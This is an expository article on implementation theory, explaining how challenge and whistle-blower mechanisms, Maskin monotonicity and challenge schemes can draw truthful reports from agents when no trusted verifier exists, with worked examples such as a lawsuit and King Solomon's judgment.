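# Challenge and whistleblower mechanisms for eliciting truthful reports without a trusted verifier

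## The problem of learning what several agents know when nobody can check

Mechanism design, a branch of economics and game theory, starts from a desired result and works back to rules that would produce it. One part of it, implementation theory, deals with a decision-maker who needs a fact that only other people know. Those people care about her decision, so each may have a reason to lie. Under a challenge mechanism, one of them can contest another's report, and the objection changes the decision or the payments. Economists call a person with good reason to make such an objection a whistle-blower, even if nobody has broken a law.

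### A judge, a firm and a supplier

*Direct Implementation with Evidence* (Banerjee, Chen and Sun, 2023) illustrates the problem with a lawsuit. A firm sues its supplier over parts it calls defective, and the supplier answers that they met the contract's specification. Both know the truth, but the judge does not, and she wants a penalty that fits the offence. The firm prefers a higher penalty and the supplier a lower one, whatever the truth is.

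The judge is the designer, who sets the rules and commits to them without knowing whether the parts are defective. The firm and the supplier are the agents. The fact the judge doesn't know is the state, which here is either "defective" or "sound". In general, the state also includes what each agent wants given that fact, and an agent's preferences in a given state are that agent's type. The social choice function specifies the outcome the designer wants in each state, which here is damages of 100 if the parts are defective and none if they are sound. A mechanism consists of the messages each agent may send and the rule that turns them into an outcome and payments. In the simplest one, each agent reports "defective" or "sound" to the judge without seeing the other's report.

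Most of the theory predicts what the agents will write using Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. The equilibrium is pure if every agent picks one message with certainty, and mixed if some agent randomises, for instance by writing "defective" three times in four.

The baseline model makes a few strong assumptions, including that the state is common knowledge among the agents, meaning that they all know it, all know that the others know it, and so on. Serrano (2003), in *The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, finds this most suitable where a few parties have dealt with each other directly, such as a home owner and a contractor who have been through the same renovation. The assumption also helps the designer. Yan (2024), in *Information About Other Agents in Mechanism Design*, shows that giving agents more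 information about one another can remove unwanted equilibria, so the designer's task can be harder when agents have only partial knowledge.

The designer must also be able to commit to the rules, because many of them threaten to fine both parties at once. Banerjee and colleagues point out that such threats invite renegotiation, since two parties facing a joint fine would both rather abandon the contract. Finally, the model requires that the designer can collect the fines and that an agent's payoff is the value of the outcome to that agent plus or minus the money, so it does not fit a supplier on the edge of bankruptcy.

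"Without a trusted verifier" means here that whoever applies the rules cannot check the facts. The judge reads the two reports, orders damages and collects fines, but she cannot check the reports by inspecting the parts. In Serrano's renovation example, the owner and the contractor both know how many days the plumber failed to turn up, but no court could establish it. Economists call such a fact observable but not verifiable. Maskin, in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, lists a court's inability to ascertain the state among the main reasons why contracts leave things out. Often there is no separate designer, and the two parties write the mechanism themselves as a contract, which the outsider only enforces. An auditor, meaning a neutral party who could learn the state at a cost and whom everyone trusted to report it, would change the problem altogether.

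### A fine for disagreement

Suppose the judge simply asks both parties. If they write the same word, she acts on it, and if they differ, she flips a coin. The firm then writes "defective" in both states, because this raises the chance of damages from zero to a half if the supplier writes "sound", and from a half to one if the supplier writes "defective". By the same reasoning, the supplier always writes "sound". The judge therefore flips a coin every time and learns nothing. In his Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design*, Maskin (2007) describes the same failure with two consumers who must share an energy source.

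A fine fixes this. When the reports differ, the judge awards no damages and charges each party 150. The payoffs are then as follows, with the firm's first in each cell and the supplier's second.

| | Supplier writes "defective" | Supplier writes "sound" |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm writes "defective"** | 100, −100 | −150, −150 |
| **Firm writes "sound"** | −150, −150 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the parts are defective and both parties write "defective". The supplier loses 100, but it would lose 150 if it alone wrote "sound". If the firm alone wrote "sound", it would give up 100 and also pay 150, so neither gains by changing its report. If the parts are sound and both write "sound", either one would lose 150 by writing anything else. Truthful reporting is therefore an equilibrium in both states, and "truthful equilibrium" has this meaning from here on.

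Any fine above 100 is enough, since 100 is the most either party can gain by changing the outcome. Banerjee and colleagues scale the general case so that no agent values one outcome more than a dollar above another, which makes any fine above a dollar enough. They call this kind of result trivial. The judge doesn't need to know anything about the parts, and she never collects the fine while the parties play the truthful equilibrium. A payment that is part of the rules but that nobody makes in equilibrium is called an off-path transfer.

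With three or more agents, the designer does not need the fine. Maskin and Sjostrom's (2002) survey *Implementation Theory* describes a designer who asks every agent to report the whole state and ignores a single dissenter from a consensus. If all the others tell the truth, no agent can change the outcome alone, so nobody gains by lying. With only two agents, the designer cannot tell which one lied when their reports differ, so the judge in the lawsuit has to fine both.

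### The shared lie

Suppose again that the parts are defective, but both parties write "sound". The firm receives nothing, although the judge would want to award it 100. If the firm alone wrote "defective", it would pay 150, so it is better off lying. The supplier has no reason to change its report either, so the lie is an equilibrium under the same rules.

Nothing in the table depends on whether the parts are defective or sound, so the firm and the supplier play the same game in both states, and every equilibrium in one state is an equilibrium in the other. A larger fine does not help, because it raises the cost of deviating alone from the lie by as much as it raises the cost of deviating alone from the truth.

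There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which the firm writes "defective" with probability 3/4 and the supplier with probability 3/8. Each is then indifferent between the two words, so neither has a reason to change. Their reports disagree with probability 9/16, and the firm loses 56.25 on average and the supplier 112.50, again regardless of the state. A designer who checked only the pure equilibria would miss this one, and according to Maskin and Sjostrom, most of the literature up to 2002 checked only those.

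The consensus rule for three or more agents has the same defect. Any unanimous report, true or false, is an equilibrium, because a lone dissenter cannot change the outcome.

Serrano suggests that truth-telling is a natural focal point, a choice people settle on because it stands out, and cites experimental evidence that people can learn to play such equilibria. This seems reasonable when nobody gains from lying. In the lawsuit, though, the firm prefers that both write "defective" in either state and the supplier prefers that both write "sound", so the word they settle on may depend on who is more stubborn.

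Agents sometimes do better as a group in an equilibrium the principal did not intend. Ma, Moore and Turnbull (1988), in *Stopping agents from "cheating"*, studied a model by Joel Demski and David Sappington in which a principal hires two agents whose production is linked. The principal's optimal contracts have the intended equilibrium, but they also have another that the agents prefer.

Auctions provide evidence from outside the theory. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), written as background to that year's economics prize, recounts Robert Wilson's finding that bidders for a divisible good can divide it among themselves at a very low price. Each bids aggressively for anything less than its expected share, which deters the others from trying to win more. Paul Klemperer has argued that this pattern has been a problem in real auctions, including the British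 electricity market. The Academy also cites work on the double auction, where buyers and sellers post prices at the same time. It has infinitely many equilibria, ranging from the best that any mechanism could achieve to no gains from trade at all.

### Full implementation

A mechanism achieves full implementation if every equilibrium, in every state, yields the outcome the designer wants. Partial implementation is a weaker goal that requires only one such equilibrium in each state, even if other equilibria yield different outcomes.

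Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Maskin meets Abreu and Matsushima*, give a demanding version of the definition. Write *f*(*s*) for the outcome the designer wants in state *s*, *g*(*m*) for the outcome the rules assign to a set of messages *m*, and *τᵢ*(*m*) for the payment to agent *i*. The mechanism must then satisfy two conditions in every state *s*:

- There is at least one pure equilibrium.
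- If the agents send the messages *m* with positive probability in any equilibrium, mixed ones included, then *g*(*m*) = *f*(*s*) and *τᵢ*(*m*) = 0 for every agent.

The disagreement fine meets the first condition but fails the second. When the parts are defective, the shared lie results in no damages instead of the 100 that *f* specifies, and the mixed equilibrium also results in fines.

The revelation principle, the best-known tool of mechanism design, is of little use against this problem. It states that if a mechanism achieves an outcome in some equilibrium, a simpler mechanism can achieve the same outcome by asking agents to report what they know, with truthful reporting as an equilibrium. The proof builds a mechanism that takes each agent's report and plays the message that agent would have sent in the old equilibrium. Nobody gains by misreporting, because the mechanism would then play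 a message the agent had already rejected. This construction preserves the original equilibrium but doesn't prevent the new mechanism from having others. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits Eric Maskin with giving the first general answer, in 1977, to when a designer can make all the equilibria good.

### What has to differ between the states

If the two parties want the same things in both states, any game the judge builds out of words, damages and fines will be the same game in both, so cleverer fines cannot help her. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that without evidence she can fully implement only a constant plan, one that prescribes the same outcome whatever the truth. They address this by letting the agents submit documents that exist in only one of the two states.

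Matsushima and Noda (2020), in *Epistemological Mechanism Design*, get the difference from agents' dislike of lying. Their planner can only make payments, and the agents don't care what she does with the answer. If it is common knowledge that all agents are selfish, truth cannot be the unique equilibrium, for the reason just given. But it can be if one of two agents has a slight distaste for lying. Each agent reports a probability *p* that the true state holds, and pays a fine equal to the squared distance between the two reports. With two states that fine is 2(*p*₁ − *p*₂)². If agent 1 is the honest one and lying lowers its payoff by *λ*(1 − *p*₁), its best report is *p*₂ + *λ*/4, up to the maximum of 1. The selfish agent does best by matching that report, which pushes both reports up, so the only equilibrium is *p* = 1 for both.

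This works because a small step away from the other agent's report costs almost nothing. In the lawsuit table, agents can only choose between two words, so a mild distaste for lying would never outweigh a fine of 150. Matsushima and Noda's theorem is more general than the example. They prove that truth is the unique equilibrium if and only if it is not common knowledge that all agents are selfish. The agents may even all be selfish and all know it, as long as there is doubt somewhere further up the chain of beliefs about each other's beliefs. This requires demanding reasoning from the agents, who must follow that chain as far as the doubt.

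The classical approach relies on preferences over outcomes that do change with the state. Maskin's two energy consumers, Alice and Bob, show how little change is needed. An authority must choose one source of energy for both. In state 1 the two care mostly about the present, and in state 2 mostly about the future. They rank the options, from best to worst, like this:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
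| **Alice** | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, gas, coal, oil |
| **Bob** | nuclear, oil, coal, gas | oil, gas, coal, nuclear |

The authority wants each of them to get a first or second choice, which means oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, and Bob prefers oil to gas in both, so over the two outcomes that matter they are as fixed in their wishes as the firm and the supplier. Asking them for the state fails. The authority instead lets Alice pick a row and Bob a column:

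| | Bob picks left | Bob picks right |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice picks top** | oil | coal |
| **Alice picks bottom** | nuclear | gas |

In state 1, Bob does better on the left whatever Alice does, and given that, Alice prefers the top, so the outcome is oil. In state 2, Alice does better at the bottom whatever Bob does, and given that, Bob prefers the right, so the outcome is gas. These preferences are all strict, so there is no other equilibrium, pure or mixed. The authority therefore achieves full implementation without knowing the state or imposing fines.

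Nuclear power is never the equilibrium outcome, but its availability keeps Alice and Bob from settling on the wrong energy source. If they tried to settle on gas in state 1, where it is the wrong outcome, Bob could switch to the left and get nuclear power, which he prefers to gas in state 1 but not in state 2. If they tried to settle on oil in state 2, Alice could switch to the bottom and get nuclear power, which she prefers to oil in state 2 but not in state 1. Neither party has such an option in the lawsuit table. A challenge that relies on preferences alone needs a test allocation, which is an outcome that gives an agent a reason to abandon a false report but never a true one.

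## When an objection to a report can be believed

Suppose the judge in the lawsuit lets the firm object whenever both reports read "sound". If an objection brings the firm damages of 100, the firm objects whether or not the parts are defective, so the judge learns nothing from the objection. If an objection only costs the firm money, the firm never objects, and the judge again learns nothing about the parts.

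Maskin (2011) uses a game by Robert Aumann to describe the same weakness in promises in *Nash equilibrium and mechanism design*. Two players move at the same time, one choosing up or down and the other left or right. They earn 9 each if they play up and left, and 7 each if they play down and right. Before they move, the first player announces that she will play up. She wants the second player to play left whichever move she plans to make, since this raises her payoff from 0 to 9 if she plays up and from 7 to 8 if she plays down. She would make the announcement whether or not it was true, so the second player has no reason to believe it.

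A test allocation avoids this problem, because the objector would want it only if the report were false.

### Putting a price on an objection

A designer must choose between options *a* and *b*. She wants *a* in state 1 and *b* in state 2. Agent 1 prefers *a* in both states. Agent 2 values the options, in money, as follows.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ***a*** | 10 | 10 |
| ***b*** | 4 | 8 |

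In state 2 both agents prefer *a*, so both gain if they report "state 1" together. A right to object does not by itself prevent this, because an objection that replaced *a* with *b* would leave agent 2 worse off by two units.

Suppose the designer offers agent 2 "*b* plus 4", meaning option *b* and a payment of 4, for contesting a report of state 1. In state 2 this is worth 12 to agent 2, against 10 for *a*, so agent 2 contests the false report. In state 1 it is worth only 8, so agent 2 does not contest the true report. Any payment above 2 and up to 6 has the same effect. With a smaller payment, agent 2 would not gain by contesting the false report, and with a larger one, agent 2 would gain by contesting the true one.

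The opposite lie, reporting "state 2" in state 1, hurts both agents, but they can still both keep telling it if the rules fine them for disagreeing. Here the designer can offer option *a* with a charge of 4. Agent 2 values this offer at 6 in both states, which is more than *b* is worth in state 1 (4) but less than *b* is worth in state 2 (8).

To set these terms, the designer must know how much agent 2 would value each option in each state, but she doesn't need to know which state holds. She cannot use agent 1 as a whistle-blower, because agent 1 has the same preferences in both states.

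The designer could also drop agent 1 and let agent 2 choose between *a* and "*b* plus 4". Agent 2 would choose correctly, but the designer would have to pay 4 every time state 2 occurred. If she keeps both agents, she can offer the 4 only to an agent who contests the other's report, and in equilibrium she never pays it.

### Maskin monotonicity

Maskin monotonicity requires a test allocation for every lie that would change the outcome. Write *r* for the state the agents report, *s* for the true state and *uᵢ*(*x*, *s*) for agent *i*'s payoff from outcome *x* in state *s*. In the version that Chen and colleagues use, a social choice function *f* satisfies the condition if, for every pair of states with *f*(*r*) ≠ *f*(*s*), there are an agent *i* and an outcome *x* such that

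*uᵢ*(*x*, *r*) ≤ *uᵢ*(*f*(*r*), *r*) and *uᵢ*(*x*, *s*) > *uᵢ*(*f*(*r*), *s*).

Agent *i* is the whistle-blower and *x* is the test allocation. The first inequality means that agent *i* gains nothing by objecting if the report is true, and the second means that agent *i* gains by objecting if the true state is *s*. For the lie "state 1" in the example, the inequalities are 8 ≤ 10 and 12 > 10.

A mechanism can fully implement a plan in Nash equilibrium only if the plan satisfies this condition. To see why, suppose a mechanism fully implements *f*. In state *r*, the agents have an equilibrium that leads to *f*(*r*). If they send the same messages in state *s*, the outcome is again *f*(*r*), which is wrong in *s*. The messages therefore cannot be an equilibrium in *s*, so some agent *i* gains by switching to another message, which leads to some outcome *x*. Agent *i* therefore prefers *x* to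 *f*(*r*) in state *s*, which is the second inequality. In state *r*, agent *i* would not have gained from the same switch, because the messages were an equilibrium. Agent *i* therefore likes *f*(*r*) at least as much as *x* in state *r*, which is the first inequality.

The argument holds whatever form the messages take, so any rules that work must contain test allocations, even if no message looks like an objection. For example, Alice and Bob only pick a row and a column, but nuclear power is still Bob's test allocation against a false claim that the state is 2.

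The name comes from an equivalent statement, which Maskin and Sjostrom use: if an outcome is right in one state, and it does not fall relative to any alternative in any agent's ranking when the state changes, then it must still be right. With money, the size of the gap between options matters as well as their order. Suppose the designer in the example had the reverse plan, with *b* in state 1 and *a* in state 2. Agent 2 prefers *a* to *b* by 6 in state 1 but by only 2 in state 2, so *b* rises relative to *a* in the state where the designer wants to drop it. To get agent 2 to object to a false report of state 1, the designer would have to charge agent 2 less than 2 for switching from *b* to *a*. To prevent false objections in state 1, the charge would have to be at least 6. No charge does both, so no mechanism can fully implement the reverse plan.

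Trade usually passes this test. Maskin and Sjostrom consider a buyer and a seller of a divisible good, where the state is the seller's marginal cost and the buyer's marginal valuation. If the two understate what a little more of the good is worth to the buyer, the designer can offer the buyer that extra amount at a price between the reported and true values. If they overstate it, the designer can offer the buyer a little less of the good and a refund between the two values. This second offer is impossible only if the plan already gives the buyer none of the good.

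Objections are harder to test in voting. Under the plurality rule, the option with the most first places wins. Suppose three of seven voters rank the options *a*, *b*, *c*, two rank them *b*, *c*, *a*, and two rank them *c*, *b*, *a*, so *a* wins. If the last two voters move *b* above *c*, *b* wins by four votes to three, although *a* has not fallen in anyone's ranking. Without money or lotteries, the designer has no test allocation that would expose a false claim that the voters still hold their old views.

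According to Maskin and Sjostrom, if voters may have any strict ranking and the plan picks a single winner from three or more options that can each win, only a dictatorship satisfies Maskin monotonicity. Rules under which agents move in turn can implement plans that fail this condition, but those rules stop working when agents are even slightly unsure of the state.

### King Solomon's judgment

In the First Book of Kings, two women each claim to be the mother of the same baby. King Solomon cannot tell which is lying, so he proposes to cut the child in two. When one woman begs him to give the baby to the other instead, he awards it to the one who begged. Serrano, following the economists Glazer and Ma, treats the story as an implementation problem. He calls the women Ann and Beth and gives them these rankings, from best to worst.

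| | Ann is the mother | Beth is the mother |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | child to Ann, child to Beth, child killed | child to Ann, child killed, child to Beth |
| **Beth** | child to Beth, child killed, child to Ann | child to Beth, child to Ann, child killed |

Solomon wants the mother to have the child. Suppose Ann is the mother, but both women report that Beth is. Beth would get her favourite outcome, so no offer would make her object. Ann would rather have the child herself whether or not she is the mother, so offering her the child would reward a false objection as much as a true one. The only other option is to kill the child, and Ann prefers that to Beth's having it only if Ann is not the mother. So no test allocation exists, and the same is true with the names exchanged. The plan therefore fails Maskin monotonicity, and no rules that use only these three outcomes can fully implement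 it. Serrano's version adds a fourth outcome, in which everyone dies, but this doesn't help because both women rank it last in both states.

In Serrano's view, Solomon succeeded because he cheated. He announced that he would follow the women's reports if they agreed and kill the child if they did not. Under that rule, when Ann is the mother, Beth does best to name herself whatever Ann says. She gets the child if Ann names her, and if Ann names herself, the child is killed, which Beth prefers to losing. Ann can then save the child only by naming Beth, so in the rule's only equilibrium the child goes to the wrong woman. In the story, the mother does give way, but Solomon then changes the rule and gives her the child. Serrano remarks that Beth would probably have started crying too if she had known he would do this, so the trick works only once.

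Solomon can solve the problem by charging for the child. Suppose the child is worth 100 to its mother and 40 to the other woman, and going without it is worth zero to either. If the women report that Beth is the mother, Solomon offers Ann the child at a price of 70. Ann gains 30 by accepting if she is the mother and loses 30 if she is not, so she objects only to a false report. He makes Beth the same offer if they report that Ann is the mother. Any price between 40 and 100 works, and the plan now satisfies Maskin monotonicity.

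A second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, would also give the child to its mother, but she would have to pay 40. *Reinterpreting King Solomon's Problem* notes that the literature generally looks for solutions in which she pays nothing. The price of 70 meets this requirement as long as nobody pays it in equilibrium. *The second-price auction solves King Solomon's dilemma* (Mihara, 2008) modifies the auction so that she pays nothing. This version works for any number of identical objects, and each agent needs to know only her own valuation and whether it is among the highest.

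The right price depends on why the false claimant wants the child. *Reinterpreting King Solomon's Problem* proposes that she doesn't value the child and gains only from depriving her rival. This would fit a woman who prefers having the child killed to losing it, and the paper derives a simpler mechanism for this case. In the offer above, the price would then have to exceed what she would pay out of spite. If she would pay more than the mother, no price can distinguish them.

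### Maskin's mechanism

A mechanism can fully implement a plan only if the plan has test allocations. Maskin (1999), in *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality*, proved that having them is also sufficient if there are at least three agents and the plan satisfies a condition called no veto power. No veto power requires the designer to want any outcome that all the agents, or all but one, rank first.

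The proof constructs a mechanism that works for any such plan. Each agent names a state, an outcome and a whole number, without seeing what the others have written. The designer then applies three rules:

1. If all the agents name the same state *r* and the outcome *f*(*r*), she chooses *f*(*r*).
2. If all but one of them do so, the dissenter gets the outcome he names, provided that it would be no better for him than *f*(*r*) if *r* were the true state. Otherwise she chooses *f*(*r*).
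3. In all other cases, the agent who named the highest number gets the outcome she named. Economists call this an integer game.

An agent who dissents from the others' report is challenging it, and the designer judges the challenge by the preferences he would have if that report were true. Suppose a third agent joins the two-option example, and the others report state 1. Agent 2 can then get "*b* plus 4", because in state 1 it would be worth 8 to him, less than the 10 he would get from *a*. He cannot get "*b* plus 7", because it would be worth 11. The designer can work this out without knowing the true state.

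Truthful reporting is an equilibrium because a lone dissenter from a true report can only get outcomes he likes no better than the one he already has. A shared lie that changes the outcome is not an equilibrium, because Maskin monotonicity guarantees that some agent has a test allocation against it, and the rule for dissenters lets that agent get this allocation by objecting.

The agents might still settle on conflicting messages. If there is one dissenter, any other agent can start the integer game by dissenting too, and can get her favourite outcome by naming a large enough number. The messages can therefore be an equilibrium only if every agent except perhaps the dissenter already gets her favourite outcome, in which case the no-veto-power condition ensures that the designer wants that outcome too. The same reasoning applies when the agents are already playing the integer game.

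The no-veto-power condition is easily met when agents divide up money or goods. Everyone wants more for themselves, so no two agents have the same favourite and the condition never applies. It can fail in voting. With four options, the Borda count gives a voter's first choice 4 points, the second 3, and so on. If two of three voters rank *b* first and *a* second, and the third ranks *a* first and *b* last, then *a* wins by 10 points to 9, even though all but one of the voters rank *b* first.

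Maskin monotonicity is not sufficient without some such condition. John Moore and Rafael Repullo found the exact requirement in 1990, but it is complicated. Roughly, the designer has to remove from a dissenter's options certain outcomes that would otherwise become unwanted equilibria in some other state. Xiong (2022), in *Nash implementation by stochastic mechanisms*, shows that lotteries make the requirement much simpler. The designer then needs to restrict a dissenter's options only in some cases where the reported outcome is already the dissenter's worst.

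With only two agents, as in Solomon's case, no majority exists to identify a dissenter. Maskin and Sjostrom explain that the designer then also needs, for each pair of conflicting reports, an outcome bad enough to deter either agent from causing the conflict by lying while the other tells the truth. The fine does this in the lawsuit. They find that such outcomes exist in most economic settings.

### The trouble with integer games

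Suppose two agents with different favourite outcomes are playing the integer game. Whichever agent names the lower number would do better by naming a higher one, so no pair of numbers is an equilibrium. Maskin's proof relies on this to rule out bad equilibria, but it also means that the theory doesn't predict what the agents would do if they reached this game.

Matthew Jackson objected in *Implementation in Undominated Strategies* (1992) that an agent may have no best reply in a game won by naming the highest number. If she expects her opponent to name 7, she can reply with 8. But if she expects the opponent to pick at random from all the whole numbers, she has no best reply, because a higher number always gives her a better chance of winning. Ruling out poor choices would rule out every number, because the next number up is never worse and sometimes better.

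Jackson also showed how much some positive results depend on such endless chains. He assumed only that agents avoid any message when another is never worse for them and sometimes better. Under that assumption, a designer who can use endless chains can implement almost any social choice function. Without them, she can implement only the rare functions that are strategy-proof, meaning that telling the truth is best for each agent whatever the others report.

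Maskin and Sjostrom reply that general mechanisms like Maskin's are meant to show which plans are possible, not to be realistic, and that anyone with a particular application should look for something simpler. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it doesn't establish whether a simpler mechanism exists.

The obvious repair is to limit the numbers, but this introduces mixed equilibria. In the modulo game, which Maskin and Sjostrom use in their version of the proof, each of *n* agents names a number from 1 to *n*, and the remainder when the sum is divided by *n* determines the winner. Any agent who knows the other numbers can still make herself the winner, so there is again no pure equilibrium. But suppose four agents have four different favourites, and each names her favourite and picks a number at random. Each then wins a quarter of the time, and no change of number improves her chances.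 Changing her reported state or outcome does not help either, since three agents would have to agree before the designer applied a different rule. The result is a lottery over four outcomes, and the designer may want none of them.

*Repeated Implementation with Finite Mechanisms and Complexity* identifies these unwanted mixed equilibria as the main drawback of finite mechanisms. *Compellingness in Nash Implementation* recounts Jackson's example of a plan for two agents that a finite mechanism can implement if only pure equilibria count. Every finite mechanism that does so also has a mixed equilibrium that both agents prefer to the outcome the designer wants, so agents who could talk beforehand would have good reason to choose it. Jackson's example places no restrictions on the agents' preferences. Chen and colleagues prove that if the designer can use lotteries and fines, a finite mechanism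 can fully implement any plan that satisfies Maskin monotonicity, even when mixed equilibria count.

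## Voluntary and involuntary challenges, and the schemes that set their terms

In Maskin's mechanism, a dissenter has to find his own test allocation and ask for it. The designer can instead list all the tests before anyone reports. To pick a test, she then needs to know only which report an agent is contesting and what type that agent claims to be. The finite mechanism of Chen and colleagues uses such a list, which they call a challenge scheme.

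### Writing the tests in advance

Write *rᵢ* for the type that agent *i* has in state *r*, and *uᵢ*(*x*, *t*) for the value of outcome *x* to agent *i* when his type is *t*. A challenge scheme assigns an outcome *x*(*r*, *t*) to every reported state *r* and every type *t* of every agent, as follows:

- If some outcome *x* satisfies both *uᵢ*(*x*, *rᵢ*) ≤ *uᵢ*(*f*(*r*), *rᵢ*) and *uᵢ*(*x*, *t*) > *uᵢ*(*f*(*r*), *t*), then *x*(*r*, *t*) is one such outcome.
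- If no outcome satisfies both, then *x*(*r*, *t*) = *f*(*r*).

These are the inequalities of Maskin monotonicity, with types in place of states. An agent challenges a report if his entry differs from *f*(*r*). If *t* is the type he would have in the reported state, the two inequalities contradict each other, so his entry is *f*(*r*) and he does not challenge.

In the two-option example, agent 1 has the same preferences in both states and therefore only one type, which never challenges. Agent 2 has a type for each state, so his part of the scheme has four entries.

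| | Agent 2 is type 1 | Agent 2 is type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Report of state 1** | *a* | *b* plus 4 |
| **Report of state 2** | *a* minus 4 | *b* |

The next table gives the value to agent 2 of the entry he would receive for each claim about his type.

| Reported state | True type | Claims type 1 | Claims type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 |

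Agent 2 loses two units from a challenge when the reported state is true and gains two when it is false, so both tests satisfy the definition. In every row of the table, he also does best by claiming his true type.

### The best challenge scheme

With more than two types, a scheme can satisfy the definition and still reward an agent for claiming the wrong type. For example, there might be a third state in which agent 2 values *a* at 10 and *b* at 9, and the designer wants *b*. Against a report of state 1, the designer might offer "*b* plus 2" to an agent who claims to be type 3. This is a valid test because type 3 values the offer at 11 and type 1 values it at only 6, while both value *a* at 10. But type 3 would rather claim to be type 2 and receive "*b* plus 4", which he values at 13.

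Either claim would expose the false report, but Chen and colleagues also use an agent's report of his own type to check what the others say about him, so they need it to be true. They prove that whenever a challenge scheme exists, the designer can build what they call a best challenge scheme, in which every agent does at least as well by claiming his true type as by making any other claim, whatever the reported state.

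To build it, she lists all the tests that the original scheme assigns to one agent's types at one reported state *r*. Each type that had a test now gets its favourite from the list, and types that had none keep *f*(*r*). In the example, types 2 and 3 both get "*b* plus 4".

The new entries are still valid tests. No outcome on the list, including the favourite, is better than *f*(*r*) for type *rᵢ*. Each type also likes its favourite at least as much as its old test, which it already preferred to *f*(*r*).

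Finally, no type gains by claiming to be another. A type with a test already gets its favourite outcome from the list, and it likes the only other option, *f*(*r*), less. If a type without a test preferred some outcome on the list to *f*(*r*), that outcome would satisfy both inequalities for this type, so the original scheme would have had to give it a test. This is a contradiction, so a type without a test cannot gain either.

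The lemma guarantees only that an agent does at least as well by telling the truth as by lying. The agent may still be indifferent between two claims, so Chen and colleagues add small lotteries to break such ties in favour of the truth.

### Objecting by choice and objecting by answering

The designer can use the same table in two ways. The first is to invite agents to object and give an objector the entry for his type. The challenge is then voluntary, and an agent who does nothing has not objected. King Solomon's offer to Ann works this way, since she decides whether to buy the child.

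Alternatively, the designer can routinely ask each agent for his type, separately from his report of the state, and look up the entry herself. Suppose the true state is 2, both agents report state 1, and agent 2 correctly reports that he is type 2. The designer compares agent 1's report with agent 2's type, finds "*b* plus 4", and applies it. Agent 2 has made an involuntary challenge to the lie about the state, even though he went along with it. To avoid making the challenge, he would also have to lie about his type by claiming to be type 1.

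"Voluntary" and "involuntary" describe the two procedures but are not established terms. Chen and colleagues simply say that one agent challenges another. *Implementation with Evidence* (Kartik and Tercieux, 2011) uses "voluntary" for evidence that agents choose to submit, as opposed to evidence that a planner picks for them.

Chen and colleagues' mechanism itself moved from one procedure towards the other. In their 2018 slides, each agent filed three reports, and the third only determined whether he challenged the other agent. The 2022 version drops that report and uses the agent's statement of his own type for this purpose too. Chen and colleagues credit the economist Phil Reny with suggesting the lemma that made this simplification possible.

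They also describe a simpler mechanism for three or more agents that falls between the two. Each agent reports only a state. If all but one report state *r*, the designer looks up the dissenter's test, using the type he would have in the state he reported. She also imposes a large fine on the agent who follows him in a fixed order. That agent would do better to copy the dissenter, so no pure equilibrium has a lone dissenter. Here the designer picks the test, but the agent still decides whether to object, because he can keep silent with a single lie, by repeating what the others say. Another weakness is that the mechanism can have unwanted mixed equilibria.

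Evidence can also produce an involuntary challenge. In *Direct Implementation with Evidence*, Banerjee and colleagues classify lies by whether documents can refute them. A document can refute a report even if the agent who submitted the document did not want to object.

### Agents who challenge themselves

If the designer derives challenges from type reports, an agent can end up challenging his own report of the state. This can happen in the mechanism in *Correlated equilibrium implementation* (Banerjee, Chen and Sun, 2025), where the designer checks one agent's state report against one agent's type report and may pick the same agent for both.

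The two-option example shows why this is useful. Only agent 2 can challenge anything there, so if he alone reports the wrong state, nobody else's type can expose him. Chen and colleagues' mechanism for two agents would detect the mismatch with agent 1's report. The 2025 mechanism does not compare the state reports with each other, so it needs another way to detect his false report.

Self-challenge, however, can give an agent a reason to lie. In state 2, agent 2 could report state 1, give his type correctly, and receive "*b* plus 4" for contradicting himself. He values that at 12, but values the outcome the designer wants at only 8.

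Banerjee and colleagues remove the temptation by also asking each agent about the others' types. An agent pays a large fine if the type that another agent attributes to him would challenge his state report. The others pay a small fine if he challenges himself and their description of his type differs from his own, which gives them a reason to describe him correctly. When he challenges himself, his own description is true because the added lotteries make honesty about one's type strictly better whenever a challenge occurs. Agent 2 can therefore expect agent 1 to identify him as type 2, and the resulting fine exceeds anything he could gain from the outcome. In equilibrium, nobody challenges himself and nobody pays a fine.

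The distinction between voluntary and involuntary challenges dates from Chen and colleagues' 2022 paper, which extends their result to plans that accept several outcomes in the same state. Under these plans, agents also name the outcome they want. An agent pays a large fine if someone else challenges the outcome he named, but not if he challenges it himself.

### Agents who may not object

The theory assumes that an agent objects whenever his test is better for him than the reported outcome. An involuntary challenge helps with only some of the agents who fit this assumption badly.

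If the designer offered "*b* plus 6" against a report of state 1, agent 2 would value it at 10 in state 1, exactly as much as *a*. Being indifferent, he might object to a true report under a voluntary procedure or claim the wrong type under an involuntary one. The designer can solve both problems by reducing the payment slightly, so that he loses by objecting to a true report. This is possible because a valid test is strictly better for him than the reported outcome when the report is false. With a payment of 4, agent 2 has a margin of two units either way.

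Fear of reprisal is harder to deal with. Suppose agent 1 can punish agent 2 for objecting, which lowers agent 2's payoff by *c*. In state 2, agent 2 gains 2 by objecting, so he keeps silent if *c* is more than 2. The same holds if the challenge is involuntary, because he can claim to be type 1 and forgo the same 2 units. If the designer knows *c*, she can add it to the payment, which must then be more than 2 + *c* and at most 6 + *c*. But if *c* may be anything from zero to 4 or more, no single payment works, because one large enough to compensate an agent who fears reprisal would tempt an agent who doesn't to object to a true report.

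An involuntary procedure makes it less comfortable for an agent who dislikes lying to leave a lie unchallenged. Under a voluntary procedure, agent 2 can join the shared lie once and then do nothing, whereas under an involuntary one he must also misstate his own preferences. Kartik and Tercieux show that, with at least three agents, the designer can fully implement any plan, including those that fail Maskin monotonicity, if two conditions hold. For any outcome, at least two agents must prefer something else, and in every state, at least one agent must dislike, however slightly, submitting a false statement of the state. The result concerns pure equilibria, and the mechanism ends in an integer game, so it does not show that a dislike of lying would have the same effect on type reports. It also gives no reason to expect that a small dislike would outweigh a serious threat.

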